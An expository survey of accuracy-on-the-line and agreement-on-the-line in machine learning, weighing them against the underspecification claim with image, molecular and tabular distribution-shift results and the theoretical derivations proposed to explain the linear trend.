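# Accuracy-on-the-line and agreement-on-the-line as evidence against underspecification

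## Held-out accuracy, distribution shift and the two rival claims

When researchers train many models on one task and plot each model's accuracy on changed data against its accuracy on ordinary test data, the points often fall close to a straight line. This pattern is called accuracy-on-the-line. Agreement-on-the-line is the matching pattern for pairs of models, with accuracy replaced by the rate at which the two models give the same answer. The underspecification claim is that good test results leave a model's behaviour on changed data largely undetermined. The two patterns suggest instead that test results come close to determining at least the model's accuracy on changed data.

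### What a held-out score guarantees

Developers usually split their labelled data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest, the held-out test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), shared held-out tests began as a tool for funding decisions and became the dominant method for evaluating models.

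A distribution is a fixed source of examples, each an input with its correct label. A developer wants to know the model's accuracy over everything the source could produce, and the test set gives an estimate from a finite sample. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, calculate that with 10,000 test examples, a 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either side of the measured accuracy, and a 99.99% interval at most two. These bounds hold however the model works, which explains much of the method's appeal. But a low test error certifies performance only on new samples that come, in the words of Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) in *Accuracy on the Line*, "from exactly the same distribution as the training set".

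Data from the same distribution as the task's training data are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). ID accuracy is accuracy on a held-out ID sample. A distribution shift is the change from the ID distribution to a particular OOD one. For example, a shift occurs when a model that learned to recognize animals from one set of automatic cameras is used on images from a new camera with a different angle and background.

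The guarantee also fails if developers have tuned the model on the test set. Recht and colleagues therefore write the change in error from an old test set to a new one as the sum of an adaptivity gap (tuning inflated the old score), a distribution gap (the new examples come from a somewhat different source) and a generalization gap (chance in drawing the new sample). Tuning is unlikely to explain the accuracy drop in their data, since later models, which were presumably tuned more heavily, lost less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones did. The distribution gap is the relevant one here.

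### Underspecification

A pipeline is the procedure that trains a model and checks it on held-out data. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so running the same pipeline with a new seed usually gives a different model.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define F as all the models that a given architecture can express, and F* as the subset whose average loss on the training distribution is close to the minimum and about equal. The pipeline could return any member of F*, and they call it underspecified if F* has many distinct members. The pipeline checks models only by their held-out score, which is practically the same for every member of F*.

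Having many equally good models can be harmless. For example, two neural networks with the same units in a different order have different weights but compute the same function. The problem arises when members of F* generalize differently. In the debate over the lines, "underspecification" refers to this harmful case, in which a pipeline can return many models that have about the same ID accuracy but behave differently under shift.

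Underspecification resembles an underdetermined system of linear equations, which has more unknowns than independent equations. Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The true relationship is y = x₁, but x₂ equals x₁ in every training example. Fitting the data then imposes only one equation, w₁ + w₂ = 1, on two unknowns. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (3, −2) all satisfy it, and all four models are perfect on held-out examples, where x₂ also equals x₁. If a distribution shift produces an example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the right answer is 1, but the models return 1, 0, 0.5 and 3, respectively. More data from the original distribution would not help. Which solution training reaches depends on where it started.

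In this example x₂ is a spurious feature, because it correlates with the label in the training data but has no correlation, or the opposite one, after the shift. D'Amour and colleagues describe the same algebra in epidemic forecasting, where early case counts determine only the growth rate, so several pairs of transmission rate and infectious period fit equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

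So even if F* contains a model that would survive the shift, nothing in the pipeline ensures that the developer gets it. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* concludes that ID validation accuracy cannot be used to choose models for OOD use without additional assumptions. It also gives a way to gauge how underspecified a task is, by training several models under a constraint that forces each to rely on different features and counting how many such models the task admits.

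### Structural conflict

Models can also fail under shift for a more familiar reason, structural conflict (sometimes called misspecification), in which the best ID predictor has to rely on something that misleads OOD. The linear example has this conflict if we change it so that x₂ equals y exactly in the training data and x₁ is only a noisy reading of y. Least squares then has a single best solution, (0, 1), and with enough data every run finds it, whatever the seed. When x₂ stops following y, all the runs fail. The model (1, 0) would have kept working, but it does worse on held-out data, so a developer who selects by held-out score rejects it.

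D'Amour and colleagues cite a case from dermatology in which a network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the photograph lacks, so the best possible ID predictor has to use the ink. In deployment, the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis, so there would be no ink yet.

Retraining with different seeds distinguishes structural conflict, where identically trained models share the fault, from underspecification, where they diverge. Removing a structural conflict lowers ID accuracy, whereas an underspecified pipeline may already be capable of returning a robust model with the same held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues argue that underspecification is common in perception tasks, because an image often contains enough relevant information to determine its label with high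 certainty. The training data lack examples that separate the relevant features from the spurious ones.

Researchers look for such faults with stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary held-out data does not test. A stratified evaluation compares a model's performance across subgroups of the ordinary test data, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted evaluation measures average performance on data from another distribution. A contrastive evaluation checks whether altering one input at a time changes the output when it should not.

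Of these, only the shifted evaluation yields an OOD accuracy that can be plotted against ID accuracy. The underspecification claim is broader. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) note that among models with equal held-out performance, some may show larger disparities between social groups than others or rely more on irrelevant information. A perfectly straight accuracy line would not refute that part of the claim.

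### The distance bound

Theorists of domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a model from one distribution to another, had already tied OOD accuracy to ID accuracy with an inequality. Write D for the ID distribution, D′ for the OOD distribution and acc(f) for the accuracy of model f:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here d is a distance between the distributions, such as the total variation distance, which is the largest gap, over all possible events, between the probability of an event under D and its probability under D′. The bound holds because "model f answers correctly" is an event whose probability is the model's accuracy, so the two accuracies can differ by at most the largest gap. If d compares only the input distributions, the bound needs another term for inputs whose correct label changes with the shift. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) derives a version that includes this term.

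If the distance is 0.2 and ID accuracy is 90%, the bound allows any OOD accuracy from 70% to 100%. Two models that both score 90% on held-out data could therefore score 70% and 100% after the shift.

Real distances are often larger than 0.2. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, by Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, approximates the distance from unlabelled samples by training a classifier to tell the two data sets apart. The distance is near 0 if the classifier cannot separate them and near 1 if it separates them perfectly. The task was to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, with clothing reviews as the target. The distance to clothing was 0.336 from kitchen appliances, 0.715 from DVDs and 0.78 from books. Guessing in a two-class task gives 50% error, so a bound with a distance term above one half guarantees nothing better than guessing. Classifiers trained on the more distant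 product types still had higher error on clothing.

### What each claim implies on a scatter plot

Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and found that under a wide range of distribution shifts, plotting OOD accuracy against ID accuracy gives a tight straight line. This line usually differs from the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, so OOD accuracy can be well below ID accuracy and still be predictable from it.

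Each model can be plotted as a dot, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. The distance bound only requires the dots to lie within a band around the diagonal, which in the earlier example extends 20 points above and below it. If the pipelines that produced the models with 90% ID accuracy are underspecified with respect to this shift, those models' dots form a vertical column, perhaps from 72% to 88% OOD accuracy. If the accuracy line holds, those dots sit at nearly the same height, and all the dots lie close to a rising line.

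Structural conflict can also give the 90% models the same accuracy after a shift, below the diagonal, because they share the fault. A fall in accuracy is therefore not evidence of underspecification, but a spread in shifted accuracy among models of equal ID accuracy is. D'Amour and colleagues accept this test. They use rank correlation to check whether stress-test scores track the small remaining differences in ID score, and they acknowledge that close tracking would mean they had defined F* too broadly.

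Some spread will appear by chance. Recht and colleagues estimate that accuracy measured on 2,000 images is uncertain by about one percentage point in either direction, so sampling error could explain a column two points tall, but not one ten points tall.

### The image data sets

Most of the evidence comes from image classification, and the same few data sets recur.

| ID data and task | OOD data |
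|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: small images in ten classes | CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2: new test sets of 2,000 images each, in the same classes |
| ImageNet: photographs in 1,000 classes | ImageNet-V2: 10,000 new photographs in the same classes |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C: the CIFAR-10 test images with artificial noise, blur, weather and digital distortion |
| FMoW: satellite images, 62 types of building or land use | later years, with accuracy taken on the worst region of the world |
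| iWildCam: camera-trap photographs, 182 animal species | cameras absent from the training data |
| Camelyon17: patches of lymph-node tissue, tumour or no tumour | a hospital absent from the training data |

Recht and colleagues made CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 by repeating the original data collection procedures. They drew on the same image sources and gave labellers the original instructions, though for CIFAR-10.1 two graduate students on the project replaced the paid students who had labelled CIFAR-10. *CIFAR 10.2*, by Lu, Nott and colleagues, added a second re-collection of CIFAR-10. Even copying the procedures this closely produced a distribution shift. Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, which suggests that small decisions in cleaning the data matter a great deal.

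CIFAR-10-C is a version of the benchmark in Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It has 15 main types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, plus one extra type in each of four categories, for the total of 19 that Miller and colleagues count.

The versions of FMoW, iWildCam and Camelyon17 used here come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten data sets with shifts that arise in real applications. The FMoW training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. iWildCam is usually scored by macro F1, which averages over species and so gives rare animals the same weight as common ones. The Camelyon17 tissue comes from five hospitals, and the main difference between them is probably staining. Koh and colleagues included a data set only if its shift substantially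 lowered performance, and they left out several realistic candidates whose shifts did not. The collection is therefore a poor guide to how often real shifts lower performance.

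## The straight-line relation between accuracy before and after a shift

### Two re-collected test sets

Every model that Recht and colleagues ran on their new test sets lost accuracy, between 3 and 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet-V2. The models' ranking barely changed. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, ranked 64th on both the old and new ImageNet test sets. The network that led on the old set, with 82.9%, came third on the new one, behind a network that had ranked fourth. Those two networks both scored 72.2% on the new set, so their change in order means little.

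A straight line described the relation between old and new scores well. In percentage points, the fits were:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes run from 1.63 to 1.76 and from 1.07 to 1.19, so both slopes are greater than 1. On CIFAR-10, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one.

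These were two mild shifts, and nearly all the models were convolutional networks.

### The procedure and the probit scale

Miller and colleagues tested how far the regularity extends. For each pair of ID and OOD distributions, they trained many models on ID data, varying the architecture, seed, optimization algorithm and amount of training data. They measured each model's accuracy on a test set from each distribution, plotted the two accuracies against each other and fitted a line. Each dot normally represents a single trained model, not an average over seeds, so the plot would show whether two runs of one pipeline differed in accuracy after the shift.

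Miller and colleagues tested about 3,000 models, 1,895 of them trained on CIFAR-10. The collection includes classical methods as well as neural networks. One is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. Random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression also worked directly on the pixels. The neural networks include dozens of convolutional architectures and a few vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Because they also tested many networks at intermediate points in training, Miller and colleagues had about 100,000 evaluations in total.

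They rescaled both axes before fitting. Accuracy must stay between 0% and 100%, so a line in raw accuracy has to fail somewhere. Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 line, for example, reaches zero at an old accuracy of 43%. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, removes these limits. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability back to z. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. It also stretches the scale near both ends, so the step from 98% to 99% is as long as the step from 50% to about 61%. The logit, a similar transform, works about as well.

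The table shows what the rescaling does for seven of the CIFAR-10 models for which Recht and colleagues list scores. The fourth column applies their raw line, and the fifth applies a line on the probit scale with slope 1 and offset −0.45.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Raw line | Probit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with learned augmentation | 98.4 | 95.5 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| Shake-Shake network | 97.1 | 93.0 | 91.4 | 92.6 |
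| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| Cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 77.3 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.0 |

The raw line is too low at both ends, by nearly two points for the best model, while the probit line stays within half a point of all seven. The comparison slightly favors the probit line, because its offset suits these seven models, whereas Recht and colleagues fitted their line to the whole collection. The scale also affects how robust the better models seem. They lose fewer points in raw accuracy, but all seven models lose about the same amount on the probit scale.

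### A worked line

Suppose a shift has an accuracy line with slope 0.9 and offset −0.5. The numbers are invented, but they are of a realistic size:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = 0.9 × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − 0.5

To predict a model's OOD accuracy, transform its ID accuracy, apply the line and transform back.

| ID accuracy | Φ⁻¹(ID) | 0.9 × Φ⁻¹(ID) − 0.5 | Predicted OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 0.71 | 0.14 | 55.4% |
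| 80% | 0.84 | 0.26 | 60.2% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.65 | 74.3% |

All three models lose between 15 and 21 points of accuracy. If the line holds, every model with 80% ID accuracy should have an accuracy near 60.2% after the shift, whatever its architecture or seed. The distance bound, with a distance of 0.2, would only place that accuracy between 60% and 100%.

### How tight the fits are

The measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy (on the probit scale) that the line accounts for. Miller and colleagues report these values for the shifts where they found a clear line:

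| ID data | OOD data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | same objects, new background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
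| FMoW | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

CINIC-10 and STL-10 are separate benchmarks with images from ImageNet and the same classes as CIFAR-10, except that STL-10 has monkeys instead of frogs. Miller and colleagues dropped those two classes and compared the other nine. In YCB-Objects, the task is instead to estimate a household object's position and orientation from a computer-rendered image. An estimate counts as correct if placing the object's 3D model accordingly puts its points, on average, within a tenth of the object's diameter of their true positions.

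An R² close to 1 is easier to reach when the models differ widely in accuracy, and this collection runs from nearest neighbours to modern networks. Suppose the models' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the probit scale. With an R² of 0.995, the line typically misses a model's OOD accuracy by 0.04 on that scale, which is a little over one percentage point for models with about 80% OOD accuracy. With an R² of 0.94, it would typically miss by about four points. So the CIFAR-10.2 fit leaves very little room for models with equal ID accuracy to differ in OOD accuracy, while the brightness fit may leave quite a lot, despite its high R².

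The iWildCam correlations are the weakest in the table, partly because the measurements are noisy. Many species have ten or fewer photographs in the test set, so the confidence intervals for macro F1 are wide. Miller and colleagues removed frames that probably showed no animal despite their labels, but this raised R² by only one or two hundredths. They fitted separate lines to models first trained on ImageNet and models trained only on iWildCam because the two groups follow different trends here.

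Some shifts do not produce a good linear fit. The relation breaks down on several CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and R² was 0.44 for Gaussian noise added independently to every pixel. Camelyon17, which tests models on tissue patches from a new hospital, gave no precise line either. On ImageNet, low-accuracy classical models fall near the line for standard networks when the shift is to ImageNet-V2, but not when it is to ObjectNet, a test set that shows objects in unusual poses and scenes. The linear relation is therefore common but depends on the shift, and a developer cannot assume it will hold for a new one.

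### Training choices move a model along the line

A developer can change a model's ID accuracy in many ways, and each could in principle change OOD accuracy by a different amount. Miller and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of model that cover low, medium and high accuracy: ridge regression on the pixels (a simple linear method), a random-features model, and a ResNet (a standard deep convolutional network).

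They first varied the models' settings, which for the ResNet were depth (18 to 101 layers), learning rate (how large a step each update takes), momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Next they tested the ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data, so each run produced 350 dots. Finally they retrained the models on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. In all three experiments the dots stayed on the line already fitted to the full collection, with an R² of 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2. The same held for CINIC-10, the fog corruption, YCB-Objects and FMoW.

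If a half-trained network and a fully trained one that saw fewer images have the same ID accuracy, they should also have about the same OOD accuracy. In the worked example, more training data might raise a model's ID accuracy from 76% to 80%, and its OOD accuracy would then rise from 55.4% to 60.2%. Neither the extra data nor a better learning rate would bring OOD accuracy to 65% at that ID accuracy. This is harder to reconcile with underspecification than a high R² across architectures, because many pipelines that differ only in the developer's choices returned models with nearly the same shifted accuracy at a given ID accuracy.

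The exception is weight decay in fine-tuned iWildCam models, which seems to change the line itself. Fine-tuning means training a network further on the task's own data after it has been trained on another data set. Such pretrained models sometimes deviate from the line.

### The correlation property

Miller and colleagues turn the pattern into a statement that one could refute. Take a pair of distributions D and D′, a family of models and an increasing function γ. The pair has the α-approximate correlation property for that family if every model f in it satisfies

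|γ(acc_D(f)) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ α

The function γ is the prediction and α is the tolerance. For the accuracy line, γ(a) = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(a) + offset).

They conjecture that the shifts from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, and from earlier to later FMoW images all have this property with a tolerance of 1%. The conjecture covers only models trained on data from D by empirical risk minimization (ERM), ordinary training that minimizes average error on the training set. In the worked example, it would mean that every ERM model with 80% ID accuracy has an OOD accuracy between 59.2% and 61.2%.

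This property is much stronger than a high R², which describes the average scatter, because it has to hold for every model in the family. A single ERM model two points off the line would refute it. It is also hard to test at this tolerance. Accuracy on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1 is uncertain by about a point, so a model that appears to break the rule may do so only by chance. Miller and colleagues describe their experiments as evidence for the conjecture, not final proof.

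The linear relation cannot hold for every possible classifier. The model in the worked example has 90% ID and 74.3% OOD accuracy on a ten-class task. If random guesses replace its answers on 17.5% of inputs, its ID accuracy falls to 76% and its OOD accuracy to 63.1%, almost eight points above the 55.4% that the line predicts. Mixing in more random guesses moves the model along a straight line in raw accuracy, which is a curve on the probit scale. Nobody would deploy the mixed model, since it is worse on both distributions than the original. Miller and colleagues suspect that the relation extends to all "useful" models trained only on ID data, but they have no satisfactory definition of useful.

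If the property holds for the shifts a developer cares about, the developer can simply choose the model with the best ID accuracy, because it will also be the best after the shift. But the tolerance makes small differences in ID accuracy unreliable for this purpose. Around 80% on the worked line, one point of ID accuracy corresponds to about 1.2 points of OOD accuracy. With a tolerance of one point, two models can miss the line by a point in opposite directions, so their order is sure to stay the same only if their ID accuracies differ by more than about 1.6 points. Leading models on a mature benchmark are often closer than that.

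Miller and colleagues add that the line usually appears for a whole group of related shifts, as it does for the four alternative test sets of CIFAR-10. A practitioner who finds a line for one shift can therefore reasonably expect one for similar shifts. Miller and colleagues also propose the line as a baseline for judging methods claimed to improve robustness.

### Later image tests, molecules and pooled data

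The relation has held up reasonably well on new kinds of image shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers under nuisance shifts, changes that should not affect the label, at continuously increasing strength. ID and OOD accuracy were again correlated. Larger models did better after the shift, but this advantage came from their higher ID accuracy. Within one family of vision transformers, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358 after controlling for ID accuracy.

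Chemists care about the same relation because they want predictions for molecules unlike those already measured. They usually create the shift by holding out a chemically defined part of the data. In materials science, for example, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, leave out one element, or one row or group of the periodic table, at a time. The models predict a number rather than a class, so average error replaces accuracy.

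*ChemTorch*, a software framework for models of chemical reactions, compares four models on several such splits, including ones that test on larger molecules than those in training or on new types of reaction. The models ranked in the same order on every split, but with only four models, this is weak evidence for a straight-line relation.

*BOOM* (2025), a benchmark of ten molecular properties, gives a more mixed picture. The broad ranking of models carried over from ID to OOD data, but the order of the top models changed. No model clearly won on ID data. Geoformer did best overall there, with the lowest error on three properties, while GotenNet had the lowest OOD error on seven, so choosing the best ID model would often have meant missing the best OOD model. But GotenNet was also consistently strong on ID data, and models that work on the graph of a molecule's atoms and bonds led on nearly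 all tasks in both tests.

The strength of the ID–OOD correlation may depend as much on how the data are split as on the models. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (Fooladi, Vu and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of the split by evaluating 14 models, from random forests to graph neural networks, on eight data sets with ten ways of splitting them. A chemist who reports a correlation therefore has to say which split produced it.

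The relation can also depend on the metric. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies provenance shift, in which data come from several sources and the mix of labels within each source changes between training and use. It measures worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of examples the model handles worst. Across five runs that differed only in their seed, ID worst-group accuracy did not correlate strongly with OOD worst-group accuracy, so it was little help in choosing among those runs. The size of the shift was a good predictor, and performance was generally higher when the test mix was closer to the training mix. However, five runs of one pipeline have similar ID scores, so they would show little correlation even if a line existed across a wider range of models.

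### Tables, and shifts that change the label

Tabular data, in which each example is a row of recorded facts such as age, occupation and hours worked, provide the clearest evidence against a general line, although one large benchmark at first appears to support one. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covered 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance, education and healthcare, and found a correlation of 0.81 between ID and OOD accuracy across all models and tasks. A regression that also included the change in the proportion of positive labels reached an R² of 0.996.

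The accuracy line concerns different models under one shift, but both figures pool different tasks, which makes them weaker evidence than they look. Every model scores high on an easy task and low on a hard one, both before and after the shift, so the pooled dots would line up even if the models within each task were scattered at random. The change in label proportions is one number per task, so adding it to the regression can only help explain differences between tasks.

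Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested that claim directly. They separate a shift into an X-shift, which changes the mix of inputs, and a Y|X-shift, which changes the probability of each label for a given input. Photographs mostly undergo X-shifts, because people label them by looking at the image, and a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when taken with another camera. A row in a table often lacks much of what determines the outcome, so the same age, education and occupation may go with an income above $50,000 in California but not in Puerto Rico.

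For each shift, they trained 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. They then split the accuracy loss of XGBoost, a strong tree-based baseline, into the parts due to the X-shift and the Y|X-shift.

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to Y\|X-shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
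| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.501 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |

The two shifts with a small Y|X component have the best fits. The size of the accuracy loss does not explain this, since accuracy falls more under the age shift than under three of the poorly fitted ones. However, Liu and colleagues created the age shift artificially by resampling Californians, because nearly all the natural shifts they found were of the Y|X kind. Among the other six shifts, the Y|X share is also not consistently related to the fit, as the taxi and accident rows show.

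The 22 algorithms also include methods designed for robustness or fairness, which fall outside Miller and colleagues' conjecture about ERM models and may cause some of the scatter. But the same 22 algorithms gave an R² of 0.841 on the age shift, so the mix of methods alone cannot explain an R² of 0.038.

Y|X-shifts are also common in this kind of data. Liu and colleagues attribute over half of the loss to the Y|X-shift in 87.2% of the 169 source-target pairs that lost more than 8 points (their introduction gives 80%). This doesn't show up in older tabular benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group in five popular data sets and tested it on the smallest, it did nearly as well as the best model for that group, so relations learned on one group largely carried over to the other. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024)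 also attributes Y|X-shifts to missing variables and hidden confounders, and builds a much larger test set of 7,650 shifts between places.

A good fit on tabular data can also mislead. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns of spurious predictions of performance under shift when researchers convert table rows to text and train classifiers on a language model's embeddings of them. It links the problem to model collapse, in which a classifier gives nearly every input the same answer. If 70% of ID examples and 60% of OOD examples are negative, every classifier that always answers "no" sits at (70, 60) on the plot. A cluster of these and a cluster of working models are enough to produce a high R², even if ID accuracy is no better than chance at predicting which working models have higher OOD accuracy. The paper also scores models by macro F1, since accuracy can hide a collapse when the classes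 are unbalanced.

Liu and colleagues also traced one failure of the straight-line relation to a missing variable. In the move from California to Puerto Rico, XGBoost's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%. When they added one census variable, how well a person speaks English, it fell only from 81.8% to 79.7%. The two models had almost the same accuracy on held-out Californian data, so a developer comparing held-out scores would have had no reason to add the variable.

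## Why the relation can come out as a straight line

The distance bound allows a wide scatter of accuracies, so explaining a tight line requires some further fact about the models, the data or both. Several researchers have proposed such a fact and derived a line from it. These derivations matter for the underspecification claim because only some of them assume that models with equal ID accuracy behave alike.

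### Image difficulty and model skill

Recht and colleagues give a short derivation in which each image has a difficulty h and each model has a skill s, both single numbers. A model classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − h), so it is right half the time when its skill equals the difficulty and 84% of the time when its skill is one unit higher. The difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation b.

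A model's accuracy is the average of Φ(s − h) over the test images. Φ(s − h) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below s − h, which is the same as the probability that Z + h falls below s. Z + h is a sum of two independent normal variables, so it is normal too, with mean m and variance b² + 1. Therefore:

accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(b² + 1))

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides removes the Φ, so accuracy on the probit scale is a linear function of skill. Suppose the original test set has difficulty parameters m₁ and b₁ and the shifted one has m₂ and b₂. Both probit accuracies are linear in the same s, so each is linear in the other:

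Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + v

u = √(b₁² + 1) / √(b₂² + 1)

v = (m₁ − m₂) / √(b₂² + 1)

The offset v is negative if the new images are harder on average, and the slope u is below 1 if their difficulty varies more. We get the example line in the previous section, with slope 0.9 and offset −0.5, if difficulty has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the shift, and mean 0.79 and standard deviation 1.21 after it. A model with 80% ID accuracy then has a skill of 1.19 and an accuracy of about 60% after the shift, as in that example.

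Recht and colleagues have some evidence that image difficulty can drive a shift in accuracy. They measured how easy a candidate image was by the share of paid workers who had picked it as an example of its class. In ImageNet-V2, this share averaged 0.73 and the models lost an average of 11.8 points of accuracy. Of two easier versions drawn from the same pool, the models lost 3.2 points on the one with an average share of 0.85 and gained 2.1 on the one with 0.93. The linear fit was good for all three versions. But the images in CIFAR-10.1 that were hardest for the models were not noticeably harder for people, so "difficulty" here means difficulty for current models, which nobody has measured independently of the accuracies it is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues also find it unclear what difficulty would correspond to in real data, and Recht and colleagues warn that their derivation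 "should not be seen as the true explanation".

The derivation cannot count as evidence against underspecification, because it assumes that underspecification does not occur. It gives each model a single skill number, and ID accuracy determines this number, so two models with equal ID accuracy must have equal accuracy after any shift. This need not hold if each model has two skill numbers. Suppose half of the ID images show animals and half show vehicles. One model is right on 90% of the animals and 70% of the vehicles, and another is right on 70% of the animals and 90% of the vehicles. Both have 80% ID accuracy, but if a shift raises the share of vehicles to 80%, the first model scores 74% and the second 86%.

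### Models that are right on the same images

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, replace skill and difficulty with two conditions that researchers can check on real models. One is dominance, which means that the stronger model is right wherever the weaker one is right. In practice, they require only that the weaker model is rarely right where the stronger one is wrong.

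They checked this on 66 ImageNet models. In every pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of images. This share was below 5% for 76% of pairs, and it fell as the gap in accuracy grew. It would be much higher if the models made mistakes independently. For example, it would be 12% for two such models with 60% and 80% accuracy.

The other condition is that the two distributions are close, in a weaker sense than total variation distance. For any three models, each image falls into one of eight groups according to which of the models classify it correctly. Mania and Sra require that the share of images in each group changes only moderately after the shift, except in the groups where all three models are right or all three are wrong. Changes in those two groups raise or lower all three accuracies equally, so they cannot bend a line. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2,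 every share p became a share between 0.69p − 0.005 and 1.38p + 0.008.

Together, the conditions limit how far the points can depart from a line. Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each fully dominates the one before. Each 10-point step then consists of the images that one model gets right and the model before it gets wrong. Closeness means that the shift can't change the size of either step very much. If both steps changed by the same factor, the three points would lie exactly on a line, so they depart from a line only to the extent that the factors differ.

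Mania and Sra also constructed examples showing that neither condition is sufficient alone. The last column of the table gives the distance of the middle model from the line through the other two.

| Conditions that hold | Accuracies before | Accuracies after | Middle model's distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance only | 60, 70, 80 | 50, 90, 90 | 20 points |
| Closeness only | 60, 70, 80 | 64.6, 57.3, 82.6 | 16.3 points |
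| Both | 60, 70, 80 | depends on the shift | at most 5.5 points |

In the second row, the models make mistakes independently, and the middle model becomes the worst of the three, although the shift is as small as the one between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

Real models dominate each other only approximately. If the weaker model can be right where the stronger one is wrong on up to 5% of images, the limit rises from 5.5 to 8.4 points. Placing the line between the three data points halves this to 4.2 points each. But the probit line for the 66 models passes within about one point of every model. The conditions therefore explain why the models lie roughly on a line, but not why they lie so close to it.

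The guarantee is even weaker on CIFAR-10, because some groups of images are so much more common in CIFAR-10.1 that the factor of 1.38 has to rise to 2.7. Mania and Sra acknowledge that this gives a poor guarantee. Only groups with a share of 3% or less need a factor that large, and the argument can tolerate some violations. But Miller and colleagues measured an R² of 0.995 on this shift, so the conditions seem to be stricter than necessary for a straight line.

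Mania and Sra's analysis also casts doubt on whether the probit scale is special. For the ImageNet models, two straight pieces on the raw scale fit almost as well as one line on the probit scale (R² of 0.997 versus 0.998). They suggest that the good probit fit may be a lucky consequence of the models lying near the edge of the region allowed by Mania and Sra's bound. If so, the fit would not show that difficulty follows a normal distribution.

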